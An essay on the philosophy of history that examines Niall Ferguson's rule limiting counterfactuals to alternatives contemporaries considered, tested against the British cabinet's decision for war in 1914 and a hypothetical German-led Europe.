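# Should historical counterfactuals be limited to options that contemporaries considered?

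## Why historians need a test for "what if" questions

Counterfactual history is the study of what would have happened if some event in the past had gone differently. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2015) traces the practice back to Herodotus, who held that the Persians would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not beaten them at sea at Salamis in 480 BCE. Modern historians have often distrusted it, partly because anyone can imagine anything. In *Virtual History*, a collection of counterfactual essays, the historian Niall Ferguson (1997) proposed that a "what if" counts as plausible only when surviving records show that people at the time considered it.

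### Causes and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. One example is "if the assassins had failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, the First World War would not have broken out". The first half, which changes the past, is the antecedent, and the second half, which states what would have followed, is the consequent. One can be plausible when the other is not. The plot against the archduke could easily have failed, so the antecedent is plausible, but some scholars think that the war would have come anyway.

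Someone who says that the assassination caused the war has taken a side on whether the war would have happened without it. If the same war would have broken out anyway, it is hard to see what the word "caused" adds. Levy makes the general point that saying X is a cause of Y implies that Y would probably have been different if X had been different. Lawyers reason the same way when they ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and Ferguson borrows this "but for" test from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré.

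The test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose that two men shoot a third at the same moment and that either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither shot caused his death. Levy acknowledges the same difficulty in history. Even if X was sufficient for Y, Y might have happened without X, because another sufficient cause may have been present. But such cases are exceptions, and nearly all the causal claims that historians make imply a counterfactual, even if it is unstated.

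### Three objections

Several eminent thinkers nevertheless rejected counterfactuals, and Ferguson quotes them at length. Benedetto Croce, the Italian philosopher, complained that historians who ask "what if" arbitrarily divide facts into necessary ones, which they keep, and accidental ones, which they may delete. Michael Oakeshott, the English philosopher, granted that Christianity might never have become the centre of our civilisation if St Paul had died at Damascus, but held that to reason from this was "the complete rejection of history". He thought historians should concern themselves only with what the evidence obliges us to believe did take place. E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, called counterfactuals a "parlour game" and suspected that the players were bad losers, people hurt by the Bolshevik victory who liked to dwell on the more agreeable things that might have happened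 instead.

Oakeshott's objection goes furthest. A historian who accepts it can no longer separate the events that mattered from those that did not, and few historians could write a chapter without making that distinction. Carr certainly could not. Levy notes that Carr described the study of history as a study of causes, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, found a counterfactual in Carr's own account of the Soviet Union. Carr insisted that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. This is the kind of "what if" that Carr disliked.

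The objection that survives is about how writers choose what to change. Croce thought the choice arbitrary, Carr thought it self-serving, and many published counterfactuals supported them. In 1931 the editor J. C. Squire published *If It Happened Otherwise*, whose eleven contributors were mostly novelists and journalists. Ferguson regards even the better essays as wishful thinking. André Maurois imagined a successful financial reform that prevented the French Revolution, Winston Churchill a Southern victory at Gettysburg, and Emil Ludwig a longer life for the German Emperor Frederick III, who died in 1888 after ninety-nine days on the throne. The three changes have little in common except that each author chose his because it let him avert the First World War. Only Hilaire Belloc imagined an outcome worse than the real one.

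Economic historians used counterfactuals more soberly. In the 1960s Robert Fogel calculated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and concluded that national output in 1890 would have been only slightly lower. The calculation is not wishful, but Ferguson finds it anachronistic because Americans of the time generally argued about where to build railways, not whether to build them. He also gives the best defence of Fogel, which is that Fogel was measuring how much railways contributed to growth, not describing a country that might have existed. This defence seems right. A historian can use an impossible antecedent to measure the effect of something like the railways, but needs one that could have occurred to find out whether events could have gone another way.

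Most antecedents of "what if" questions could not have happened. Ferguson points out, for example, that no sensible person wants to know what would have happened in the revolutionary year 1848 if the whole population of Paris had suddenly sprouted wings. Logic allows this question and countless others. Some are obviously absurd, but others look respectable and are nearly as useless. As Levy says, history might have taken an endless number of paths from any starting point, and nobody can observe the ones it did not take. Historians therefore need a way to choose which alternatives are worth examining, preferably one that a hostile reader could check.

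### Changing as little as possible

Many historians use a method that goes back to a 1905 essay by the German sociologist Max Weber. The philosophical paper *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* describes his procedure. The historian imagines one or a few of the causes changed and asks whether one would still expect the same result. That expectation rests on what Weber called empirical rules, which for human affairs means general knowledge of how people tend to act in a given situation.

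Weber called what the procedure establishes "objective possibility". A historian who calls an outcome possible in this sense is claiming to know that conditions at the time could have produced it, judging by general experience. This differs from the "possibly" of a bystander who is asked whether a train has already gone through a station and doesn't know. Weber took his main example from Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity, who believed that the battle of Marathon had decided between a free Greek culture and a priestly one under Persian protection. If a Persian victory could have brought about the priestly culture, the battle mattered enormously. Weber contrasted it with two shots fired just before the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848. Meyer judged that the city was so tense that any accident would have started the fighting. The result would have been much the same without the shots,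 so a historian can leave them out of the explanation.

This works well for weighing a cause once the historian has chosen one to remove. Weber wrote very little about how to remove it, as *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* points out. Levy credits him with the principle that a counterfactual should make as few changes to the real world as possible, and Weber's phrase "one or a few" gives that reading some support. Later writers made the principle explicit and called it minimal rewrite. Geoffrey Hawthorn, a Cambridge sociologist, looked for the closest possible world in *Plausible Worlds* (1991), where he considered a France without the plague, an America that stayed out of Korea and a different course for early Italian painting. Ferguson thought the Korean case was the most believable because it rested on American diplomatic documents.

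Counterfactuals should change little for the same reason that experiments have controls. If two things change at once, nobody can tell which made the difference. The Franz Ferdinand example meets this standard very well, because so many accidents had to line up for the plot to succeed that Levy judges failure to have been the likelier result beforehand. He contrasts it with the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Whatever could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that no one could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy in particular. The rule applies only to the antecedent. A small change may have enormous consequences, and the purpose of the exercise is to find out whether it does.

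By the mid-1990s political scientists had a fuller list of requirements, which according to Levy were first turned into systematic rules by Tetlock and Belkin (1996) in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The author must state the antecedent and the consequent clearly. The assumptions that connect the two must be consistent with each other and with the antecedent. The antecedent must respect minimal rewrite, and the reasoning must agree with well-established theory and known statistical regularities. Finally, the same reasoning should have implications that can be checked against evidence from elsewhere, a requirement called "projectability".

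A clear counterfactual specifies both what changes and what follows. "If the assassination had failed" might mean that the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, missed, that he missed the archduke but killed the archduke's wife, or that nobody made an attempt at all. Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. Similarly, "no war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, no world war in the summer of 1914, or no world war for several years. But adding detail also makes a counterfactual less probable. Levy explains that the probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Levy therefore prefers a moderate amount of detail in both halves of the claim.

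*Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* discusses two chapters in Tetlock and Belkin's volume that show minimal rewrite in use. Yuen Foong Khong asked what would have followed if Britain had stood up to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed too firmly in appeasement for a change of mind to be a small adjustment, so Khong looked for another prime minister. He found three candidates who were on record as taking a harder line towards Germany: Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the common belief that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 if President Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. They rejected the antecedent because, before the Soviet build-up began, Kennedy had no reason to suspect that missiles were coming, and the elections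 that might have given him a domestic motive were still months away.

Both verdicts are reasonable, but applying the "minimal" rule means judging what the situation allowed rather than measuring the size of the change. Replacing the head of a government looks like a bigger change than having a president issue a sterner warning. Yet Khong's change passes because the conditions for it existed in British politics in 1938, while Kennedy's warning fails because the conditions for it did not exist in Washington.

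### Whose judgement?

In passages that Ferguson quotes, Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, says that a sense of history is mostly the ability to distinguish what happened from what could have happened, and both from what could not. Berlin's historian works like a detective, rejecting nearly all the logical possibilities and keeping those with some initial plausibility. The standard is what "men, being men, could have done or been". This is hard to fault as a description of how good historians think, but it is less useful when two of them disagree, because neither can inspect the other's sense of what men could have done.

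Marc Bloch, the French medievalist, used dice to explain the problem. Before the throw each face has one chance in six, and after it there is nothing left to calculate. A past event is like a die that has already landed, so it seems odd to speak of its probability. Bloch's solution was for the historian to imagine being in the time before the event and gauge its chances "as they appeared upon the eve of its realisation". Hugh Trevor-Roper, the Oxford historian, asked for something similar. He wrote that there are real alternatives at any moment, and that we learn from history only if we briefly live as the people of the time lived, with their problems still unsolved.

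Ferguson treats the three as making almost exactly the same point. Their points are close, but Berlin's standard is what a historian judges human beings were capable of, while Trevor-Roper's is the situation as the people in it faced it. Trevor-Roper's own practice shows how easily a historian can shift from one to the other. He asked whether a wiser king than Charles I or James II could have kept an authoritarian monarchy in England, as many European countries did, and suggested that if Charles had had a few more years, age might have weakened his parliamentary opponents. The question is a good one, but the comparison with the rest of Europe comes from a historian who knows how the other monarchies fared. Only evidence from the time could show whether anyone at Charles's court was counting on the opposition to grow old.

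Weber argued that a historian can repeat the calculation Bismarck made before the war of 1866 and has a better chance of getting it right, because the historian has since learned whether Bismarck read the conditions correctly. If so, contemporaries may have missed options that were open to them and debated others that were hopeless. But knowing the outcome also allowed Squire's contributors to find the one change that would have spared them the war of 1914. Who, then, decides what was plausible, the historian or the people who were there?

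## Ferguson's rule of 1997 and the argument for it

Near the end of his introduction to *Virtual History*, Ferguson answers the common complaint that counterfactuals rest on things that admittedly never happened, so nobody knows enough to say which of them are plausible. He calls the answer "very simple" and says historians should count as plausible or probable only those alternatives "which we can show on the basis ..." that people at the time "actually considered".

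A chapter by Alvin Jackson, a historian of Ireland, shows why this answer is better than it may seem. Jackson asks what would have followed if Parliament had enacted Home Rule, meaning Irish self-government within the United Kingdom, in 1912. Nobody can observe that Ireland, but the bill existed, and anyone can read what members of Parliament said when they argued over it. Their consideration of the alternative left evidence even though the alternative never came about. Ferguson remarks that Oakeshott, who wanted historians to keep to what the evidence obliges them to believe, seems to have overlooked this point. The rule also partly meets Croce's complaint, because historians no longer choose what to change by taste alone.

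### The rule and the record requirement

After giving his reasons, Ferguson adds that historians can "legitimately" consider only those scenarios that contemporaries also "committed to paper (or some other form of record)". The record must have survived, and historians must have accepted it as a valid source. This record requirement is worth keeping separate from the rule itself, as the political scientist Colin Elman does in his contribution to Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*. People don't record every option they consider. If a minister thinks about resigning but tells nobody and writes nothing down, his resignation satisfies the rule but not the record requirement.

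The two conditions overlap, since the rule already demands "contemporary evidence", but the record requirement narrows the kind of evidence that counts. Lebow observes that people only occasionally leave evidence of their motives, and that historians more often infer them from personality, goals, past behaviour and the constraints of the situation. Such an inference might persuade a reader that the minister had thought of resigning, but it would not meet the requirement without a record in which somebody mentions the idea.

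It is unclear how strictly Ferguson meant the rule. He calls it the "key methodological constraint" of the collection, and Sian Griffiths (1997), in *The virtual past master*, an interview published shortly before the book, called it "inviolable". The version she quotes omits "plausible" and keeps only "probable". An outcome with one chance in five is plausible but not probable, so a historian who kept to probable alternatives would have to ignore many of the dangers that worried people most. "Plausible" fits the book better. Yet immediately after announcing the constraint, Ferguson says that the alternatives contemporaries saw as realistic provide the "essential starting point" for each chapter, which leaves an author free to go further.

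### The argument

Ferguson packs most of his reasons into one long paragraph. Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. What is now the past was once the future, and the people of the time knew no more about it than we know about ours.
2. Most of them considered more than one way that things might go.
3. Until one outcome came about, it was no more real than the others, though it may look likelier now.
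4. History is the history of recorded thought.
5. Historians should therefore attach equal significance to every outcome that people thought about, and should not let their knowledge of what happened obliterate the rest.

The opening claims are hard to dispute, and Ferguson allows that some people took no interest in the future, and that others felt sure of it and were sometimes right. Carr accepted much the same facts but drew the opposite conclusion. He complained that people who study contemporary history remember when all the options were still open, and so find it hard to adopt the attitude of the historian, for whom the outcome has closed them. Ferguson wants historians to recover this sense of open options, which Carr wanted them to get over. Ferguson told Griffiths that people at the time had several plausible scenarios in mind, and that what happened was very often not the one they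 had thought most plausible.

The argument succeeds as a case for recovering past uncertainty. People act on what they expect, so to explain a choice, historians need to know what the chooser thought the alternatives would lead to. Levy agrees that historians have to know the futures that people once compared, which are now alternative pasts. Hindsight makes it harder to recover how uncertain those futures seemed. Levy and Lebow both cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that people who know how something turned out come to think that outcome was more likely all along.

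Lebow and Philip Tetlock tested a remedy on foreign-policy experts. They asked one group how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. They gave a second group three moments at which the crisis might have taken a different turn, and a third group the same three moments with arguments for why each was plausible. The more help the experts had in imagining alternatives, the less inevitable the crisis looked to them. But imagining alternatives can also make them seem too likely. In an earlier experiment that Lebow cites, people who read invented life histories of patients after therapy came to think those lives more likely, even when told that the histories were hypothetical. If any vivid story becomes more believable when told, historians have a good reason to prefer the stories that people at the time were already telling each other. This is a stronger argument for the rule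 than some of Ferguson's own.

Ferguson's argument depends far more on his fourth premise, that history is the history of recorded thought, than on the others. He adapts it from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, adding the word "recorded" in brackets, and introduces it with an "if". Without this premise, the argument contains no reason to rank outcomes that people thought about above those that could have happened without anyone thinking of them. But a failed harvest is part of history even if nobody foresaw it, and Ferguson says a few pages earlier that the weather was probably the main influence on most people's well-being until the late nineteenth century.

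Ferguson presumably uses "equal significance" to mean that all the outcomes contemporaries thought about equally deserve consideration. He can't mean that they were all equally likely, because he also wants historians to judge probabilities, and contemporaries themselves thought some outcomes likelier than others.

Even if all five steps are granted, they establish that every outcome contemporaries considered deserves attention, whereas the rule is that only those outcomes do. To turn the argument into a test of what was possible, Ferguson would need to add that contemporaries, between them, overlooked nothing that could have happened. If passing the test is also to prove that an alternative was possible, he would need to add that they never took an impossibility seriously. He defends neither claim. He reaches the rule by changing the verb. After quoting Berlin on what men "could have done",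 he offers as "another way of putting this" that historians are concerned with possibilities which "seemed probable in the past".

In *The Possibilities of History*, the philosopher Daniel Nolan separates the alternatives that were feasible from the much larger number that someone might merely think possible. He also notes that some probabilities reflect only our ignorance, while others seem to measure real chance in the world. For example, a general's estimate before a battle depends on what the general knows, but the actual chance of winning depends on the ground, the numbers and the weather, including anything the general has got wrong about them.

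Ferguson also has a practical motive. He says his conditions narrow the range of counterfactuals and make counterfactual history practicable. They do, but so would a rule that allowed only counterfactuals about battles. The need for some limit is a reason to look for one, but it can't show that Ferguson's rule admits the right counterfactuals.

Ferguson gives a reason to doubt his rule. He writes that people have usually based their predictions on defective theories, whether they believed in a Supreme Being, Reason, the class struggle or the racial struggle, and that these theories misled them about how well they could predict. He even thinks that belief in such theories made the wars and conflicts studied in his book more likely. If every member of a government were convinced that war was fated, their papers might contain no discussion of lasting peace, and a historian who followed the rule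 would then have to treat lasting peace as implausible. Ferguson calls virtual history "a necessary antidote to determinism", but in this case the historian would be adopting the determinism of the people under study.

### What the wording leaves open

Readers have disagreed even about whether the contributors to *Virtual History* followed the rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history* (2005), thought most of them were "fairly rigorous" about it. Lebow thought some of the best chapters, including those on England without Cromwell and on a British America, had sensibly ignored Ferguson's criteria. Readers may disagree partly because the rule can mean several things.

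Ferguson's rule leaves unclear whether being considered is enough to make an alternative plausible or is only a minimum requirement. The word "only" suggests a minimum, but the instruction to attach equal importance to everything that contemporaries contemplated suggests that consideration is enough. The difference matters in the case of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who flew to Britain in 1941 to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union. There is plentiful evidence that Hess considered this option, yet Nolan calls his prospects of success remote, to say the least. If consideration were enough, one man's hope would make an Anglo-German pact in 1941 a plausible alternative. The rule is much more credible as a minimum, but then the historian still has to judge, by some other means, which of the considered options could have worked.

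Even as a minimum, Ferguson's rule is stricter than a test he applies earlier in the same introduction, where he criticises *If I Had Been*, a collection in which historians write as famous leaders and correct those leaders' mistakes. One contributor, writing as the Japanese prime minister Tojo, wins the war by attacking the British and Dutch empires instead of Pearl Harbor. Ferguson objects that such essays depend on what we know about the consequences rather than on "the options and data actually available" to the people concerned. But an option can be available to someone who never thinks of it. A historian could work out which options were available to Tojo from shipping, oil stocks and the positions of fleets. The rule as finally stated also requires that somebody thought of the option at the time.

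It is also unclear whether the rule covers only decisions or also the outcomes that people expected. Gelman takes it to be about possible actions that historical figures were considering, and Home Rule fits that reading well. But Ferguson writes more loosely of alternatives, outcomes, possibilities and scenarios, and several of his contributors change things that no government could have chosen. Diane Kunz, for example, asks what would have happened if President Kennedy had lived. If the rule is about decisions, only the assassin's deliberations matter. If it includes expected outcomes, Kennedy's survival qualifies easily, because nearly everyone in November 1963 expected him to live. They may not have considered it, though, since people seldom consider what they take for granted.

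The rule can hardly cover everything that follows from the change. According to Griffiths, Kunz concludes that Kennedy would not have withdrawn early from Vietnam and that there might have been no Great Society, the programme of social reform that Lyndon Johnson announced in 1964. Nobody in 1963 could have considered the absence of a programme that did not yet exist. Ferguson's afterword combines all the chapters into one alternative history running from 1646 to 1996, in which Margaret Thatcher loses the Falklands and Michael Foot wins the elections of 1983 and 1987. Nobody in the 1640s could have considered those outcomes either. To be workable, the rule has to cover only the antecedent and leave the consequent to the historian's reasoning, which fits Ferguson's remark about a starting point.

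The rule also leaves unclear whose thoughts count, since "contemporaries" could mean anyone alive at the time. In drawing lessons from the chapters, Ferguson moves within a single sentence from "informed contemporaries" to "decision-makers". In Khong's example from 1938, the politicians on record as wanting a harder line towards Germany did not include the prime minister. A counterfactual in which Britain resisted therefore satisfies the rule if the views of any well-informed politician count, but it is doubtful whether it does if only the prime minister's deliberations count. Some events depend on people in neither group. In May 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft to Red Square, and Lebow recounts that Gorbachev used the incident to purge the military of many hard-liners. Historians may well want to know how Soviet politics would have gone without the flight, though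 Rust, who decided whether to make it, was neither a Soviet decision-maker nor an informed observer of Soviet affairs.

Limiting the rule to leaders would not make it easy to apply, because it can be very hard to establish what a leader seriously considered. For their work on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed many former officials, but they found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Lebow adds that Khrushchev told different officials whatever they wanted to hear. A note of such a conversation would satisfy the record requirement but might be worthless as evidence of what he was considering.

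Finally, Ferguson does not say how closely the recorded option must match the counterfactual. Andrew Roberts, for example, asks in his chapter what would have happened if Germany had invaded Britain in May 1940. Hitler did order preparations for a landing, but in July, after the fall of France. In May the French army was still fighting. A historian could truthfully say either that the Germans considered invading Britain or that they did not plan to do so in May, and the rule doesn't specify which description to use. Hardly any counterfactual would pass if the match had to be exact, because people don't write down their alternatives in full, but nearly all would pass if a loose match were enough, since even a passing mention of peace, which somebody has made in most wars, could count as considering it.

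### The outcome nobody expected

Midway through his argument, Ferguson admits that attention to the alternatives matters even more when the actual outcome is one which "no one expected", by which he means one that people did not think about at all until it happened. This admission causes more trouble for his argument than he seems to notice.

Lebow lists events that experts had thought improbable, such as peace between Egypt and Israel and the end of the Cold War, and he says that President Sadat's trip to Jerusalem seemed almost unthinkable beforehand. But experts who judged an event improbable had considered it, and Sadat must have considered his own trip before making it. Ferguson's rule can therefore allow surprises of this kind, provided that it does not require people to have thought the outcome likely, but it excludes outcomes that nobody had thought of.

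Ferguson mentions in passing that King Alexander of Greece died from an infected monkey bite in 1920, and that Churchill blamed the death for a major war between Greece and Turkey. It seems safe to assume that nobody in Athens had considered this danger before the bite. Since the king did die this way, an event can be possible even if no contemporary considered it.

The king's death is a problem for Ferguson's rule even if, as a defender might answer, the rule applies only to things that did not happen and may work well enough for those. Suppose that the monkey had never come near the king, and that a historian in that world asked what would have become of Greece if the king had died from a monkey bite in 1920. Nobody would have raised the possibility in a letter or minute, so by Ferguson's rule the question would be implausible. Yet it would have been a good question, because in our world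 the king did die that way and the answer is part of Greek history. Whatever danger the animal posed did not depend on whether the king died. Some of the things that nobody foresaw happened and others did not, and there is no reason to think that only the ones that happened were possible.

Ferguson instead concludes from the unforeseen outcome that historians should attach greater importance to the possibilities that people contemplated than to an outcome they did not anticipate. This is right for explaining what people did. Nobody in Athens can have acted in the spring of 1920 out of concern about a monkey, so the bite does not help explain their motives at the time, though it helps a great deal to explain what happened to them next. Ferguson's "double rationale" for counterfactuals is that historians need them both to test claims about causes and to see the past as it looked to the people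 in it. His rule follows much more naturally from the second aim than from the first.

The best repair is to read the rule as a limit on what historians can responsibly argue, rather than as a claim about what could have happened. On this reading, an alternative that nobody is known to have considered may have been possible, but historians aren't entitled to call it plausible, because the evidence is missing. Much of Ferguson's language suits this version. He speaks of the alternatives that "we can show" people considered and of what historians can "legitimately" examine, and in the 2017 forum he bases the record requirement on what historians can know. The repaired rule is consistent with outcomes that nobody expected, since it no longer implies that they were impossible. Historians also accept a similar restraint everywhere else, and don't say, for example, that a king married secretly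 merely because nothing rules it out.

Under the repaired rule, if nobody recorded an alternative, a historian can conclude only that its plausibility has not been shown, which is much weaker than concluding that events could not have gone that way. The rule also depends on the claim that what contemporaries wrote about their future is the only good evidence of what might have been. Ferguson makes this claim towards the end of the introduction, where he says that the probability of an alternative can be inferred only from contemporaries' surviving statements about their future.

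This is too strong. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter used pre-war figures from Prudential life-insurance policies to project what British death rates would have been between 1914 and 1918 without a war. Winter then compared these with the actual deaths to work out the losses in each five-year age group. People in 1914 had considered staying at peace, so the antecedent passes Ferguson's test. But the probabilities came from tables of who had died and at what age, which would have been just as useful if no contemporary had written about the future. Similarly, a historian could learn from tide tables and shipping lists whether a landing was feasible on a given night, even if no admiral had thought of it.

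Ferguson concedes that how much the record requirement excludes depends partly on luck, since there is "nothing inevitable" about which documents survive. He adds that historians distort an object's significance as soon as they identify it as evidence. Suppose that a council debated two alternatives with equal seriousness and that a fire later destroyed the minutes of one debate. If the rule were a test of what had been possible, the fire would have made one alternative impossible long after the event, which is absurd. If the rule only limits what historians can argue, they have lost a case they could otherwise have made, as happens with every kind of historical claim when records burn, and they could make it again if someone found a copy of the minutes.

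## The rule tried on 1914: Britain's choice and Germany's army

Ferguson's own chapter in *Virtual History*, "The Kaiser's European Union", asks what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the First World War. He returned to the question in *The Pity of War* (1998), arguing in a passage Lebow quotes that if Britain had stood aside, even for a few weeks, continental Europe could have become "something not wholly unlike the European Union we know today". The case is a fair test of his rule because nineteen ministers made Britain's decision in under two weeks, and several of them kept diaries or wrote indiscreet letters.

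### What the cabinet considered

In late July 1914 Austria-Hungary was about to attack Serbia, which it blamed for the assassination at Sarajevo. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Britain had an entente with France but not an alliance, and ministers disagreed about what the entente committed them to do. The Liberal cabinet kept no formal minutes, so Patrick Jackson (2015), in *John Morley's resignation in August 1914*, reconstructed its meetings largely from the prime minister H. H. Asquith's letters to his confidante Venetia Stanley and a memorandum by John Morley, a minister who resigned over the war.

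The cabinet first discussed the crisis on 24 July. By Morley's account, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told his colleagues that they must decide whether to take an active part alongside France and Russia or "preserve an absolute neutrality". Ferguson's antecedent, British neutrality, was therefore one of two options that Grey put to the cabinet that day. Asquith leaned towards it and wrote to Stanley that he saw no reason why Britain should be "anything more than spectators".

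Grey could not win over a majority in the week that followed. Young, in *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914*, cites the journal of Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, who told Asquith on 26 July that he could not be a party to British participation under any circumstances. On 27 July David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, told the editor of the *Manchester Guardian* that there was no question of joining a war "in the first instance". John Burns, the president of the Board of Trade, wrote that the cabinet "decided not to decide" on 29 July. It instructed Grey to tell the French and German ambassadors that Britain could promise neither to stand aside nor to join in. Ministers also agreed that defending Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed in 1839, was more a question of policy than of legal obligation.

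By 1 August Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, wanted to mobilise at once, while Morley wanted a declaration that Britain would stay out whatever happened. Asquith wrote in his account of that day that Grey would resign if the cabinet adopted "an out-and-out and uncompromising policy of non-intervention", and that he himself would go too (*Asquith's notes, 1 August 1914*, reproduced on the website From the Heart of Europe).

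The decisive day was Sunday 2 August. At breakfast Asquith assured the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain had "no desire to intervene". According to *Asquith's notes, 2 August 1914* (From the Heart of Europe), he added that Germany could largely rule intervention out by leaving Belgium alone and keeping its fleet out of the Channel. Before the cabinet met, Lloyd George and Harcourt told Asquith that they represented eight to ten colleagues who would not go to war for Belgium. Asquith reckoned that three-quarters of the Liberals in the House of Commons opposed intervention. Yet by the end of the day the cabinet had promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet, and Burns and Morley had resigned. Sir John Simon, the attorney general, and Lord Beauchamp resigned the next morning but soon changed their minds. Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared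 war. According to Hansard, Asquith confirmed to the Commons on 5 August 1914 that he had accepted three resignations, those of Morley, Burns and a junior minister.

Neutrality passes Ferguson's rule on any reading. The people who had to decide considered it, some of them resigned over it, and written evidence survives from both sides. The Journal of Liberal History (2015) still described Harcourt's journal, which contains the remark about eight to ten colleagues, as "a new source". Historians hardly needed it to meet the rule's requirement for a written record, because Morley's nephew had published the memorandum in 1928.

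The same documents also show what ministers expected from neutrality, and this evidence gives Ferguson less support. Asquith thought that if Grey resigned, "the whole thing would break up". On 2 August Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, promised his party's backing for any measures in support of France and Russia. Herbert Samuel, the local government minister, feared that a split would produce either a coalition or a Conservative government, and was certain that either would go to war. *More than spectators*, published in The Conversation, explains that Asquith could use this prospect to warn his colleagues against breaking up the government. A vote for neutrality might therefore have delayed British entry only by about the time it took to form a new ministry.

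Lebow reports that Ferguson wrote of Britain standing aside "even for a matter of weeks". A short delay fits this evidence better than lasting neutrality does, and it also fits Lloyd George's remark about not joining "in the first instance". Another possibility was to fight only at sea. On 2 August Asquith wrote that sending the army to the Continent was, "at this moment", out of the question, and the cabinet did not agree to send it until 6 August, two days after declaring war. Jackson complains that ministers never properly discussed a naval war, though it, like neutrality, would have left the French without British troops.

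The historian Max Hastings, in the Carnegie Council's *Catastrophe 1914* (2013), says that Britain could not plausibly have remained neutral while Germany took control of the Continent. This is hard to reconcile with the number of ministers who wanted to try neutrality in the first days of August. But the views of Asquith and Samuel support his claim for the following months, since both doubted that a government could survive even the decision to stay neutral. Ferguson's rule allows both the short delay and lasting neutrality, because contemporaries discussed both, but the two would have led to very different wars.

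### Six steps to a German-led Europe

The reviewer in American Diplomacy's *The Pity of War* (2000) praised Ferguson for exploring "the realistic options open to decision makers at the time", then rejected the conclusion that Britain should have let Germany dominate the Continent. There is nothing inconsistent in this, because most of Ferguson's argument comes after the antecedent. Lebow complains that he offers no chain of logic from a German victory to a peaceful Europe that its members accept, and names the developments that the argument takes for granted:

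1. Germany defeats France, which does not get rapid help from the British army.
2. Germany defeats Russia as well.
3. Berlin organises the Continent in a way that benefits other nations.
4. Those nations become reconciled to German dominance.
5. Germany is satisfied, fights no more wars in Europe and demands no more colonies.
6. German politics and culture change until the country is roughly as liberal and peaceful as it is today.

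People in 1914 did consider a German victory over France and Russia. Germany's Schlieffen Plan relied on beating France before Russia finished mobilising, and Grey warned the Commons that all of western Europe might fall under a single power. But Lichnowsky told Asquith that Germany, with its army split in two, was far more likely to be crushed than France was, and Morley warned his colleagues that a German defeat would leave Russia supreme. Lebow notes that even Ferguson, elsewhere in *The Pity of War*, is not confident that Germany would have beaten the French if British troops had not been there.

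The best evidence that a German leader thought about organising the Continent is the September Programme, a list of war aims dated 9 September 1914 from the office of the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. WBUR's *Lost History excerpt* (2012) describes the peace he had in mind, which included a central European economic association "under German leadership" and a single customs unit from the Pyrenees to the Baltic, big enough to match the United States. This looks something like a common market, but Germany would have dictated the terms, and Russia would have had to give up Poland, Ukraine and its Baltic provinces. A customs union might still have enriched its weaker members, but that is an economic question, and the chancellor's wish for such a union is not evidence either way.

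The programme's date matters more than its contents, because Bethmann's office drew it up five weeks after Britain had entered the war. On 29 July, when he still hoped to keep Britain out, Bethmann had offered not to annex French territory in Europe and to restore Belgium's territorial integrity after the war. Yana Skorobogatov, who reviewed *The Pity of War*, reports Ferguson's belief that Germany would have honoured such a bargain and calls it "extremely optimistic, if not baseless". The offer also protected French territory only in Europe. It left Germany free to take French colonies, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a victorious Germany would have made no more colonial demands.

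Whether the September Programme reveals what Germany had wanted all along is part of a much older dispute. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, Fritz Fischer studied the decisions of July 1914 to trace the origins of Germany's war aims, and held Germany responsible for much of the tension that made a local war so dangerous. Gerhard Ritter, Egmont Zechlin and other West German historians replied that Germany had fought a defensive war. In *The illusion of limited war*, an essay first published in 1969, Konrad Jarausch (2012) asks whether Germany unleashed the war deliberately to become a world power or backed Austria merely to defend a weakening ally. If Fischer was right, British neutrality would have done little to moderate German terms, whereas Ritter's view makes Ferguson's argument more plausible.

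Ferguson's rule does not help with this quarrel, because Britain was already fighting Germany when Germans wrote anything dated after 4 August. Nobody knows what Bethmann would have written, if anything, had Britain stayed neutral. British hostility may have hardened his demands. But the *Lost History* excerpt explains the programme by the prospect of victory on the Marne, the river east of Paris where the armies met in September, and that prospect would have been at least as good with no British troops in France. The same difficulty grows with each later link in a counterfactual chain, as the world the historian describes moves further from the one the surviving documents concern.

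Reconciliation to German rule is the step with the least support in the ministers' papers. Jackson lists how serious German supremacy would have been among the questions the cabinet failed to address. The clearest sign of how conquered people might have felt was that the French still resented losing Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. *Still Not Over Over There?*, a review in The Nation, adds that after 1914 both sides came to see the war as a struggle between good and evil, which would have made it much harder for former enemies to share a union. Ferguson could answer that a short war without Britain would have caused less hatred. That is reasonable, but it rests on his judgement about how people come to hate each other, not on what anyone considered at the time.

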